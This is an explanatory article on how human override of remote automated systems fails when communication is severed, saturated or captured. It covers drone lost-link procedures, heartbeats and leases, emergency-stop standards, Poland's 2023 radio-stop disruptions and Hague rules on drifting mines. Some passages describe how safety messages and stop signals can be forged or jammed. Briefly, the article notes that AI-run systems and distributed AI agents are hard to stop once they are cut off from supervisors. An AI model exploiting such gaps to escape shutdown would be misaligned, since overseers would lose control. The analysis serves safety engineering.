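# Losing human override of distributed automated systems when communication fails

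## How people control machines at a distance, and how the link can fail

People control many machines remotely. Dispatchers open and close breakers in substations a hundred kilometres away, and pilots in an office fly drones that carry parcels across a city. Suppose one such office has six pilots on duty and forty drones in the air. The mobile phone network carries both the drones' position reports and the pilots' commands. All forty markers on the map suddenly stop moving. A pilot commands one drone to return, but nothing on the map changes. Nobody in the office can tell whether the drones are still flying their routes, have turned back, or if some have come down.

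The pilots have lost their override, which is a person's ability to stop, redirect or take over an automated system while it is running. An override that works at a distance needs a control channel, the path that carries commands to a machine and reports back from it, whether by wire, radio or network. At close range the channel can be very short. *Killswitch Protocols*, an essay by Alston, Killian and David on who should hold the power to stop a system, describes the first emergency stop for a nuclear reactor as a man with an ax standing beside a rope. If the reaction ran away, he would cut the rope and a control rod would drop into the core. A channel that covers a long distance depends on many more things, including software, passwords and other companies' cables, and any of them can fail while the machine itself still works.

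PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, which reproduces a glossary entry of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air regulator, divides the link between pilot and aircraft into an uplink that carries instructions to the aircraft and a downlink that carries its status to the pilot. The FAA's *N JO 7110.724* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, counts the failure of either one as a lost link. That is sensible, because a pilot needs both to see what the aircraft is doing and to be able to change it.

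### Severed, saturated and captured channels

A severed channel carries nothing because of a fault, damage, jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise) or an attack. A saturated channel works, but it receives more requests than it or the people behind it can handle in time. Suppose the phone network is working when a sudden storm makes all forty drones request a decision in the same minute. If each decision takes a pilot two minutes, the last four aircraft wait twelve minutes before anyone looks at them. A captured channel also works, but it carries commands from someone other than the rightful operator, such as a thief with a pilot's password or an enemy who can imitate the control room's signal.

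Military planners expect all these problems. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons lists possible causes of failure, including communications degradation, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, human error and bad code (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023).

These failures can look identical to the operator. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a founding paper on what the parts of a computer network can know about one another, defines a component as knowing a fact exactly when the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to that component. A drone's marker on the map stops moving if the drone has crashed, if it is healthy but its radio is dead, or if a thief has taken control of it. An operator who sees a still marker therefore does not know that the drone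 has crashed, even if it has.

Saturation makes this worse, because the office can't tell a late reply from a lost one until the late one arrives. Any deadline for declaring a link dead is therefore a guess about how slow a working link can be. The office may not notice that a channel has been captured, because whoever controls it can keep sending reassuring reports. The drone also can't tell why the office is silent. The cause could be a broken antenna, a fire in the control room, a busy pilot, or a pilot who sees no need to intervene.

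Sometimes a third party can find out that a link has failed. Under the FAA notice, some unmanned aircraft that lose their link switch their transponder, the device that identifies them to radar, to the code 7400, which alerts a controller who has no connection to the drone company. Other aircraft still sent an older code, 7600, and controllers were to treat those as lost links too. Another remedy is out-of-band access, a second route to a system that does not depend on the network the system runs on, such as a satellite radio on a drone that normally uses the phone network. It helps only to the extent that the two routes do not share a cable, a power supply or a password.

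### What the machine does on its own

Once the link is lost, the machine does whatever its designers chose beforehand, which is called its lost-link behaviour. The few options are to stop, carry on, return home, act on earlier orders, or hand authority to someone nearby.

Stopping suits a machine that is on firm ground with nobody behind it. A self-driving car that cannot continue its trip must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It may have to drive further to get there, because stopping on a level crossing, for example, would not be safe. Carrying on makes sense when the rest of the job is short and known in advance. For example, an operator can program a small survey drone to finish its mapping flight without a link.

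Small drones more often fly home when they lose the link. A common open-source autopilot takes the aircraft to a set height and flies it to the spot where the operator armed it. A helicopter-like aircraft then lands, while a fixed-wing one circles. The manual of DroneUp, a drone company, describes much the same manoeuvre on a pilot's command, in which the aircraft abandons its mission, holds its altitude, steers around no-fly areas and lands where it took off. After a lost link, however, nobody can change the plan if the landing site is no longer clear.

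Letting a machine act on earlier orders after it loses contact raises harder questions, especially for weapons. Before its 2023 reissue, the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons said that if communications fail, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack targets that an authorized human had not already selected. The rule does not stop a weapon from attacking targets selected earlier, even though the human can no longer call off the attack. Giving authority in advance to act without further orders, usually if contact is lost, is called pre-delegation. Armed forces gave human commanders this kind of authority long before they had drones.

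Giving someone near the machine the authority to stop it removes the need for a long-distance link. Alston and colleagues discuss the Toyota assembly lines on which any worker who saw a problem could stop the whole line, and they credit the practice with part of the company's success. They also think it probably worked only because of the trust inside the firm. More generally, they argue that each additional person with access to a stop switch gives a hostile person another way to reach it.

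Other people have to plan around what an aircraft does when it loses its link. A copy of FAA rules for controllers, *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, lists the minimum that a lost-link procedure should contain: the route, the points where the aircraft will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and the places where the flight will end if recovery is not feasible. According to the FAA glossary entry in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure*, the flight must be terminated if the operator cannot re-establish the link. Controllers would like to know in advance exactly where the aircraft is going, but *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper on lost command links, calls for procedures flexible enough to fit many situations and to land the aircraft safely even when the weather changes.

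Engineers also classify systems by what happens when they fail. A fail-safe system is built so that a failure, including loss of the channel, puts it in its least dangerous state. On a heavy truck, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off against springs, so if an air line bursts, the springs apply the brakes and stop the truck. A fail-operational system is built to keep working through a failure because stopping would itself be harmful. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can keep flying if one engine quits. A fail-deadly system is built so that losing contact with command permits or triggers an attack. A familiar example from films is a bomb that goes off when the bomber releases a switch, so shooting him detonates it.

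The truck's brake and the bomber's switch are mechanically similar. Each is a spring with something holding it back, and the designer decides what the spring will do when released. The "least dangerous state" is not always obvious. An electric lock that opens when a building loses power lets people escape a fire, but it also lets thieves in. Someone has to choose how the lock will fail before the power goes out, usually without knowing which emergency will come.

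### The Two Generals problem

Over a link that can lose messages, an operator and a machine can never both be sure that they agree. The operator can send a command, the machine can confirm it, and the operator can confirm the confirmation, but no number of further messages will settle the matter for both. E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber published a proof of this in 1975, as a story about gangsters. The database researcher Jim Gray retold it in 1978 with generals, and his version became the standard one. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes the problem as the first in distributed computing that anyone proved unsolvable.

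In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

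General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B cannot tell whether it did and knows that A will not attack without it. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement and wait to hear whether that message arrived, so the generals cannot attack even though every message gets through.

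The proof counts the messages that arrive before the attack.

- With no messages delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack.
- Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, and that someone proposes a scheme that works with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack just the same if the messenger vanished. The scheme promises that both generals attack or neither does. The other general must therefore attack too, with or without the last message. But then the last message did no work, and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

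So one message is not enough, nor two, nor any finite number.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires all of these levels of knowledge, and each delivered message adds at most one. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later treatment, states that under any correct protocol for the problem, neither general ever attacks. It also reports a more general theorem that where communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge with no communication at all. The two sides can therefore rely only on what they settled before they parted.

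How much of this applies to a stop button? Less than one might expect at first. An acknowledgement does tell the sender that the message arrived, so an operator who receives a genuine report of "stopped" knows that the order got through. And an operator who wants a drone on the ground need not act at the same instant as the drone. For a plain stop order a humbler fact is enough: a channel that can lose one message can lose every copy of it. Send three copies over a link that loses one message in ten at random, and only one order in a thousand fails. A jammer or a digger through the cable takes all three copies together. **A stop command can be remote, or it can be guaranteed, but it can never be both.**

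The two generals problem returns in full when two ends must change together. For example, when one control room hands a drone over to another, exactly one of them must be in charge at every moment. If the old room lets go first, the drone may have no pilot. If it waits until it is certain the new room will take over, it waits forever, because messages over an unreliable link can't provide that certainty.

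*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* calls the classic model very weak because it allows every link to fail in every round of messages. Most networks do far better than that on most days, but an operator has to plan for a severed channel, in which every link does fail in every round.

### Running only while permitted

A machine usually runs until it receives an order to stop. Designers can avoid the problem by making it run only while it keeps receiving permission. If the link breaks, permission no longer arrives and the machine stops without needing an order.

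The simplest form needs a heartbeat and a watchdog timer. A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals to show that the link and the sender are working. A watchdog timer is a local clock that triggers a set action when no heartbeat arrives in time. The office might send a heartbeat every second, and each one would reset the drone's watchdog to zero. If the watchdog reached ten seconds, the drone would land. The clock and the landing rule are both on board before take-off, so they are part of what was arranged before the office and the drone separated.

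A lease is permission to act that expires unless it is renewed. Cary Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, applied the idea to computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. In their example, a workstation fetches a program and receives a ten-second lease, during which it may use its copy without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to install a new version has to wait until every leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out. If a workstation has dropped off the network, the server waits for the lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds plus a small allowance for differences between the clocks. By then the workstation has stopped relying on the old copy, even though the server has received no message from it.

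The same reasoning applies to drones if a permit to fly takes the place of the file. The office stops renewing the permit, waits for its term to end, and can then rely on it having expired, even if no drone reports back. A control room that restarts after a crash must also wait for the length of the longest permit it might have issued.

In these terms, the usual arrangement is a lease that never ends. Gray and Cheriton describe a file system of the time, Andrew, that in effect worked this way and relied on the server to tell each computer when a file changed. If the server could not reach a computer, it let the change go ahead, and the computer kept using stale data until it next made contact. A check every ten minutes limited the damage. A drone that misses a recall order also keeps acting on outdated information, and many machines have no such regular check.

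Leases also make it easier to control many machines at once. For files that every computer used, Gray and Cheriton proposed that the server broadcast one renewal to all of them at regular intervals, and leave a file out of the broadcast when somebody wanted to change it. The server then did not have to contact each machine and handle all the replies at once. An operator could similarly ground one drone out of forty by leaving its number out of the broadcast.

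The scheme depends on reliable clocks. If the drone's clock runs slow, or the office's runs fast, the office may treat a permit as expired while the drone is still flying on it. Errors in the other direction only make the drone stop early. Gray and Cheriton require at least a known limit on how far the clocks can drift, and they exclude certain Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part behaves in arbitrary or inconsistent ways. A captured channel is one of the excluded failures. Someone who holds the operator's keys can renew the lease for as long as they like, so a lease protects against a lost connection but not against an impostor.

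A heartbeat meant to show that an operator is present must also come from the operator. In 2003 a train driver at Waterfall, near Sydney, had a fatal heart attack at the controls. The train had a pedal that should have applied the brakes when the driver's foot came off it, but the weight of the driver's body held it down. Many railways now require drivers to release the pedal and press it again when a signal sounds. A heartbeat that a server sends automatically has the same weakness as the Waterfall pedal, because it shows only that the server is running, not that anyone is watching the screen.

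The main drawback is that losing the link stops the machine. A tunnel, a software update or a minute of bad reception halts a machine that was working properly, and anyone with a jammer can halt it on purpose. An aircraft can't simply stop, so an expired permit has to trigger another manoeuvre, such as landing or flying home. A longer lease allows for longer gaps in contact, but it also lets an out-of-control machine run for longer. Engineers set the length using timing calculations and safety standards. Renewing leases frequently can add little traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model of one file server, ten-second leases produced only 4.5 percent more traffic than permanent ones.

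False stops also change how people behave. Many motorboats have a cord from the person steering to a switch that cuts the engine if that person goes overboard. Some people find the cord a nuisance and fix it to the boat instead, and some of the accidents that followed were fatal. In a fleet, the stops also happen together, since one failed network can ground all forty drones within the same ten seconds. When the network returns, all forty need permission from six pilots to start again, and the requests overload the restored channel.

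## The emergency stop, from a wire to a network

Factories and railways used electric current and compressed air to make machines run only while they had continuous permission, long before anyone sent that permission over a computer network.

### Current and air as permission

The red button on a factory machine usually belongs to an energise-to-run circuit, in which the machine can move only while current flows. A small current runs in a loop through every stop button on the machine and through an electromagnet, which holds shut a heavy switch, called a contactor, that feeds the motor. Pressing any button opens the loop and turns off the magnet. A spring then pulls the contactor open, and the motor loses power. A cut cable, a loose screw or a dead power supply has the same effect.

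A designer could do the reverse and send current only when somebody presses the button. That circuit would work just as well when first installed. But if a rat later chewed through the cable, the machine would keep running, and nobody would learn of the damage until they needed the button.

In George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, the locomotive pumped air down a pipe to apply the brakes, so a burst pipe left the train without them. His automatic brake, a few years later, kept the pipe full of compressed air while the train ran. The pipe also filled a reservoir under each carriage. When the pressure in the pipe fell below that in the reservoir, a valve let air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. The brakes therefore came on whether the driver lowered the pressure to slow down, the pipe burst, or the train broke in two, in which case both halves braked.

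### How a wire can fail unsafely

The dangerous fault in an energise-to-run loop is one that keeps the current flowing. If something crushes the cable and presses the wires on either side of a button together, the current bypasses the button and pressing it does nothing. The contactor can also fail if a surge melts the surfaces of its contacts and welds them together. The spring then cannot pull them apart when the magnet releases, and the motor keeps running.

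A closed valve can similarly disable air brakes. In Paris in 1988, a passenger pulled the alarm on a commuter train. While trying to release the brakes afterwards, the driver mistakenly shut a valve in the brake pipe. Lowering the pressure at the front then no longer applied the brakes on most of the carriages. The train hit another at the Gare de Lyon, killing 56 people.

Engineers deal with such faults by doubling the circuit. The button gets two contacts, each in its own loop, and each loop controls its own contactor. The two contactors are wired in series on the motor's supply, so either one can stop the motor. A monitoring relay compares the loops. If one opens and the other stays closed, the machine still stops, and the relay blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Many relays also send test pulses down the wires to find short circuits.

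A welded contactor goes unnoticed while the machine runs, because both contactors are supposed to be closed then. The weld shows up at the next stop, which is one reason to press emergency buttons on a schedule. Having two contactors also helps less when one event damages both, such as a surge that welds them.

### What the standards require

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops on most machines. People must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The design must also let people press the button without first considering what will happen. That would be hard to achieve for an aircraft, and the standard excludes machines whose risk an emergency stop would not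 reduce.

ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, which must not replace guards and other safeguards. Someone has to notice the danger before the button can help.

Stopping a machine does not always mean cutting its power at once. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* puts in plain words:

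- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A heavy drum might coast for a minute after a category 0 stop, while its own motor could brake it in a few seconds, so category 1 would be safer. ISO also notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by electromagnetism and would release it if the current failed. The drawback of category 1 is that the stop relies for a few seconds on the motor drive, which may be the part that has failed. A timer that cuts the power even if the drive has not stopped the machine limits this risk. Category 2 never cuts the power, and wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's guide, rules it out for stopping when there is danger. ABB's *Safety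 manual for robot* accordingly allows only categories 0 and 1 for the emergency stop.

ISO's rules also require the stop to last until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine. NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from a US engineers' society, describes an accident that shows why restarting needs its own rule. In 2023 the driverless trucks at a coal mine in Queensland lost contact with their central systems. An excavator operator lowered his bucket to the ground and climbed out of the cab. While he was on his way back, the link returned, and a truck started moving again, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. ISO's reset rule may not cover such a case, because it applies to emergency stops and a truck that halts after losing its signal may not have made one.

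### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Wired loops become awkward as a plant grows. A line with two hundred stop buttons needs a lot of cable, and a mobile robot cannot trail a cable. Factories already connected controllers, sensors and motors through networks called fieldbuses, and engineers wanted to send stop signals over them too.

Designers can treat the network as a black channel, which means they assume it is unreliable and put all the checking into the devices at its two ends. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2021), standard IEC 61784-3, builds on this approach. The alternative is to certify the whole network for safety. Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* lists what would then need approval, including every repeater, hub, switch and router.

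The method resembles a correspondence between two people who do not trust the post. They number their letters, agree how often to write, and add up the characters at the bottom of each page. The post office can be as bad as it likes, because the reader will notice. A safety device checks its messages in much the same way:

| What goes wrong | How the receiving device notices |
|---|---|
| Loss | A number is missing, or no message arrives before the deadline |
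| Delay | The deadline passes |
| Repetition or wrong order | The number is old or out of sequence |
| Corruption | The checksum does not match the contents |
| Message from the wrong device | The code for sender and receiver is wrong |

If a check shows that the device can no longer rely on the messages, the device puts the machine into its safe state, usually by stopping it. This works like the energise-to-run circuit, with messages in place of current. Each good message means "the button is not pressed", and the machine may run only while such messages keep coming.

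Checking the time between messages can miss a serious delay. One of the examples in IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the amended edition, is a delay that grows slowly. Suppose a device sends a message every 100 milliseconds, but a queue in the network delays each one by a millisecond more than the last. The messages arrive 101 milliseconds apart, close enough to pass a simple timer check. By the thousandth message, the delay has reached one second. The receiver can detect this fault only by checking a message's age, for example with a time stamp or by timing a reply.

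No set of checks catches every bad message. A 32-bit checksum, for example, lets through roughly one in four billion randomly scrambled messages. The IEC therefore has designers estimate the residual error rate, the rate at which bad messages pass every check, and compare it with the safety level they claim.

These calculations concern accidents. An attacker writes "the button is not pressed", adds the next number and the right address, and works out the checksum with the same published formula that the real device uses. Two of the standard's terms can mislead. "Masquerade", one of the listed errors, is explained by Control Design as an ordinary message that happens to resemble a safety message. "Connection authentication", one of the remedies, relies on a code that identifies the sender, which catches a misdirected message but offers no protection once an attacker has copied the code. IEC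 says the standard does not cover security and refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443.

The devices need a secret key to keep out forgers. The sender uses the key to compute a tag for each message, and nobody without the key can produce a valid tag, but a jammer can still stop the machine.

### How far the machine travels first

A cut wire stops a machine almost at once, but a lost network link takes longer to detect. For example, a cart might move at 2 metres per second and receive a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds. If its watchdog triggers after three misses, up to 0.3 seconds pass after the last heartbeat received, and the cart travels up to 0.6 metres before it starts to brake.

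Why not stop at the first miss? Suppose the radio loses 1 percent of messages, each independently of the others. The cart expects 864,000 heartbeats a day, so it would stop thousands of times. Three misses in a row have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which gives roughly one false stop a day. Each extra miss allowed makes false stops a hundred times rarer and adds 0.2 metres:

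| Misses before stopping | Distance before braking | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 m | About one a day |
| 4 | 0.8 m | About one in four months |
| 5 | 1.0 m | About one in 32 years |

Allowing five misses instead of three seems worth the extra 0.4 metres. Even with a hundred such carts, a warehouse would have a false stop only about once every four months.

Real radio links tend to lose messages in bursts rather than independently, as assumed above, because whatever blocked one message is often still there for the next. Suppose steel shelving blocks the signal for one second in every hundred. The average loss is still 1 percent, but each gap now blocks ten heartbeats in a row, so the cart stops 864 times a day whether the limit is three misses or five. To keep the cart running through the gaps, the watchdog would have to allow eleven misses, and the cart would travel 2.2 metres before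 braking. An engineer setting the limit therefore needs to know how long the gaps last, not just the average loss rate.

### Poland's radio-stop signal, August 2023

Late on 25 August 2023, someone began using radio signals to stop trains around Szczecin, in north-western Poland. A railway spokesperson said that more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. The operator reported delays on more than 20 connections, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Between the stop signals, the railway's radios played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

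The signal is a short series of tones on an analogue radio channel, and it has the same effect on a train as a burst pipe in its air brake. When the train's receiver picks up the tones, a valve in the brake triggers a sudden stop, as the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik explained in Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*.

The railway left the system open because a driver who sees a derailed wagon on the next track has no time to look up a password. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, told The Record that any train or post can use the system to stop all trains within a small radius (*Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*, 2023). The signal has no encryption or authentication, and the instructions for making it are public. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) put the cost of the equipment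 at under $100.

On the morning of 27 August, somebody sent three more false signals, this time in the north-east. Police arrested two men in Białystok that day, one of them a serving police officer. The Record conflates this incident with the one at Szczecin, but the charges concerned only the signals of 27 August. Prosecutors counted 18 trains that had stopped or been at risk of stopping. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) put the total for the weekend at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed, in at least four regions. Another 25 stopped on the following Tuesday, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*.

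False stop signals had been common for years, though the music and the war next door made this look like a new kind of attack. Z Biegiem Szyn, a Polish railway magazine, printed yearly totals of 541 in 2018, 709 in 2019, 537 in 2020, 557 in 2021 and 482 in 2022, an average of about three every two days. The head of PKP PLK, the company that runs the tracks, told the news agency PAP in a written statement that such signals delay passenger trains by anywhere from under a minute to about 15 minutes and never affect safety, Radio Kraków reported.

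The second claim is too strong. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes a man who used the signal for more than a year to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław, until his arrest in April 2025. The agency said he had risked a large-scale disaster. In the Białystok case, though, the judges found no direct danger, and one remarked that the trains had stopped and the system had worked. TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary* reports that an appeal court sentenced one of the men to a year in prison and fined the other 16,000 zloty.

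A stop that anybody can trigger also lets an attacker halt trains, and Poland's railway was carrying weapons to Ukraine. But PKP PLK pointed out that radio-stop is not part of rail traffic control, as *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports, so an intruder cannot use the signal to send a train onto the wrong track.

Poland has been slow to replace the analogue stop with digital radio, called GSM-R. In 2023 it expected to have the new system by 2025. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the equipment stood along about 1,600 of the 13,800 kilometres planned, and that it could not give a finishing date (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The analogue stop could not be switched off completely until the digital system was running. Every train company also has to change its radios, which PKP PLK estimated would cost about 200 million zloty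 in total. The first sections went live in December 2025, and in February 2026 PKP PLK announced an extension to about 1,500 kilometres (*Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce*, 2026).

American railways have a similar weakness. A researcher found in 2012 that radio signals could lock the brakes of many US trains, and the industry had only recently begun to fix the flaw when 404 Media's *Hackers Can Remotely Trigger the Brakes on American Trains* reported on it in July 2025.

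### Wire and network compared

A wired stop can cut a motor's power even if the machine's software has crashed, because it doesn't depend on that software. A network stop usually shares something with the machine it controls, such as a cable, a power supply or a processor. Sharing a cable does little harm if the machine stops when it loses the signal, but sharing a processor is worse because the faulty program may be the one that has to carry out the stop. The NSPE article argues that factories used to get this right, because a local controller could close a valve on its own and the network only monitored or coordinated it. In newer systems run by AI, the article says, the rules and records are often kept in a distant data centre, so the machine keeps making decisions after it loses the connection to its supervisor. Stopping AI agents that run on many computers presents a similar difficulty.

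**Authentication.** A wired button works for anyone who presses it, but the factory's walls and the people nearby limit who can reach it. A radio signal passes through walls, so it needs a secret key. Keys can also block legitimate signals. For example, a train with an expired key might be unable to warn the train behind it. One compromise is to let anyone use the buttons and brake handles on the machine and require a key only for remote stops. The rules for restarting can be even stricter, since a delayed restart is rarely an emergency.

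A passenger who pulls the emergency brake must be on the train and stops only that train. The Polish radio signal stops every equipped train in range, and the sender may be in a flat. This is useful when there is a wreck on the line, but it also lets a prankster stop many trains, and being able to send the signal from a distance makes the sender harder to catch.

A cut wire in an energise-to-run loop stops the machine, so people notice the fault, but a short circuit stays hidden until a test or an emergency. A network can report far more than a simple loop, including which button somebody pressed and how many messages went missing, but an attacker who has captured the channel may forge those reports. A stopped machine also does not show why it stopped. In the Białystok case, railway staff had to check each alarm before the trains could move again.

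To change what a wired stop does, someone has to work on the machine in person. Bridging the button's terminals with a wire disables the stop, but only on that machine, and an inspector can see the wire. A software update can change what the stop does on a thousand machines overnight without changing how the buttons look, so it can easily correct a mistake on all of them or introduce one.

The owner may not know what the software does. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes 30 Polish trains that would not run after a competitor of their manufacturer had serviced them, although nothing was wrong with them. Hackers hired by the service company found code that could immobilise a train under set conditions, such as after more than ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Their findings suggested that the manufacturer had put the code there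 deliberately.

Intruders can also change software. In some attacks on power grids, they locked the operators out of their own controllers. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code. These controllers were the computers that shut the plant down in an emergency. They detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which exposed the intrusion. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but somebody had left the switch in the position that allowed changes.

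## Naval mines and the first rules for weapons that lose their operator

Nobody can shut off a mine adrift at sea by hand, as they could a factory machine whose stop button has failed, because nobody knows where the mine is and touching it may set it off. In 1907 governments agreed on what such a weapon must do once its owner no longer controls it, which seems to be the first international rule of its kind.

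### Cable-controlled mines and contact mines

A naval mine is an explosive charge in the water that damages or sinks ships. Harbour defenders used controlled mines, which lay at known spots near the shore and were connected by electric cable to a station on land. The American naval officer Bagby explained in *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) that such a mine could not fire until an observer in the station completed the circuit. The observer could watch a ship and fire when it was over the mine. If the station had no view of the water, each mine could signal when a ship touched it, and the observer decided whether to fire. The observer could also leave the switch closed, so that the mines went off on contact, and open it when a friendly ship needed to pass.

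The switch on shore was an override, and the cable was its control channel. If the cable broke, the mine could not fire. This made the mine safer for shipping but weakened the harbour's defence, since an enemy could disarm the minefield by dragging a hook through the cables. Bagby quotes a mining expert who wanted guns or patrol boats to guard the cables.

A contact mine carried its whole firing circuit inside its case and exploded when any ship touched it. The type that navies used most in the First World War had horns sticking out of the case, each with a glass tube of acid inside. When a hull broke the tube, the acid ran into a battery cell, which produced the current that fired the charge. The cell held no acid until then, so it could not run down while the mine was in place.

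Laying controlled mines required a friendly shore, heavy cables and calm weather. A ship could drop contact mines quickly, even off an enemy's port, but the mines were just as dangerous to the side that laid them. In its war with Japan in 1904–05, Russia lost two ships to its own hastily laid contact mines. It then waited for controlled mines to arrive from home before mining the entrance to Port Arthur, its naval base in northern China.

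### Mines adrift after the Russo-Japanese War

Russia and Japan laid some 3,000 to 5,000 anchored mines around Port Arthur, according to an American navy memorandum in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906). The mooring chains rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms, and the mines drifted away. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout might see it in calm weather. If it broke near the seabed, the weight of the hanging chain held the mine just under the surface, out of sight. Ships reported 100 to 150 of these mines, a small percentage of the number adrift, according to the memorandum.

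In September 1905, the month the war ended, a squadron of American warships steamed safely past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later, a merchant steamer following the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China. Port Arthur surrendered at the start of January 1905, but eight of the ships sank that year and three more in 1906, when Russia and Japan were at peace. The list leaves out small boats. The Press's *The Peace Conference* (1907) reported China's statement that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors during the war.

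### The one-hour rule

The US Navy Department wanted a complete ban on unanchored mines. One draft would have allowed those that became harmless "after a limited time", and the department objected that governments would disagree about how long that was. If there had to be a limit, the department thought it should be no longer than a torpedo's run, which lasted only minutes.

Governments took up the question at the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907. The Spectator (1907) noted that Russia and Japan, which had just fought each other with mines, both wanted to prohibit the unanchored kind entirely. Smaller navies that were still growing wanted to keep mines for slowing down pursuers and for blockades, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts. The compromise was Hague Convention VIII. In the text that the State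 Department published, Article 1 forbids three things:

1. laying unanchored automatic contact mines, unless their construction makes them harmless within an hour of the layer losing control of them;
2. laying anchored automatic contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
3. using torpedoes that do not become harmless after they miss.

Chatham House explains that the one-hour limit gave a fleeing warship time to drop mines behind it and escape, while protecting merchant ships that came along later.

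Article 1 legally requires a lost-link behaviour, which for an unanchored mine amounts to a watchdog timer. American drifting mines had a valve that sank them one hour after laying, Bagby writes. Nobody could extend that hour. The mine did not have to detect that it had lost its operator, because the crew lost control of it more or less when it went over the side.

An anchored mine can be designed to disarm itself when its mooring breaks, much as a train's brakes engage when the brake pipe loses air pressure. In one common design, the pull of the mooring cable holds a safety switch closed against a spring. If the cable breaks, the spring opens the switch and the mine can no longer fire.

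Neither mechanism needs a message from the owner, and a merchant captain can judge the danger without one. If he knows that a fleet left an area two hours ago, he can work out that any drifting mines it laid should be dead. In a two-knot current, a mine that stays live for an hour drifts two nautical miles in that time, while one that stays live for a month could drift up to 1,440.

The rule gives nobody an override, though. If a crew drops a drifting mine and then sees a passenger ship heading for it, all they can do is warn the ship.

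### What the convention left out

Article 1 sets no time limit for a mine whose mooring holds. Under Article 3, governments at war must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", the vague phrase that the US Navy had objected to. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones, but only once military needs permit. Under Article 5, each country must do its utmost to remove its mines after the war. The United Press Association's *Floating Naval Mines* reported that during the conference Britain accepted a Dutch proposal to allow anchored mines that became harmless in two hours, and that Germany resisted it with support from Austria and Russia.

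This is a large gap, since most mines at the time were anchored. An intact mooring shows only that the mine is still where someone laid it. The mooring keeps the mine armed even when nobody is in control, just as the pedal under the dead driver's foot at Waterfall kept the train running.

**States outside the treaty.** Article 7 says the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party. The Dutch government keeps the treaty, and its record, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907), does not list Russia. Italy, Iran and Turkey (then the Ottoman Empire) signed but never ratified. Russia, Italy and the Ottoman Empire all fought in the First World War, so the convention did not strictly bind any country in that war. Thailand ratified but opted out of the one-hour rule. About thirty of today's states are parties, while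 more than fifty have naval mines, according to *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law*.

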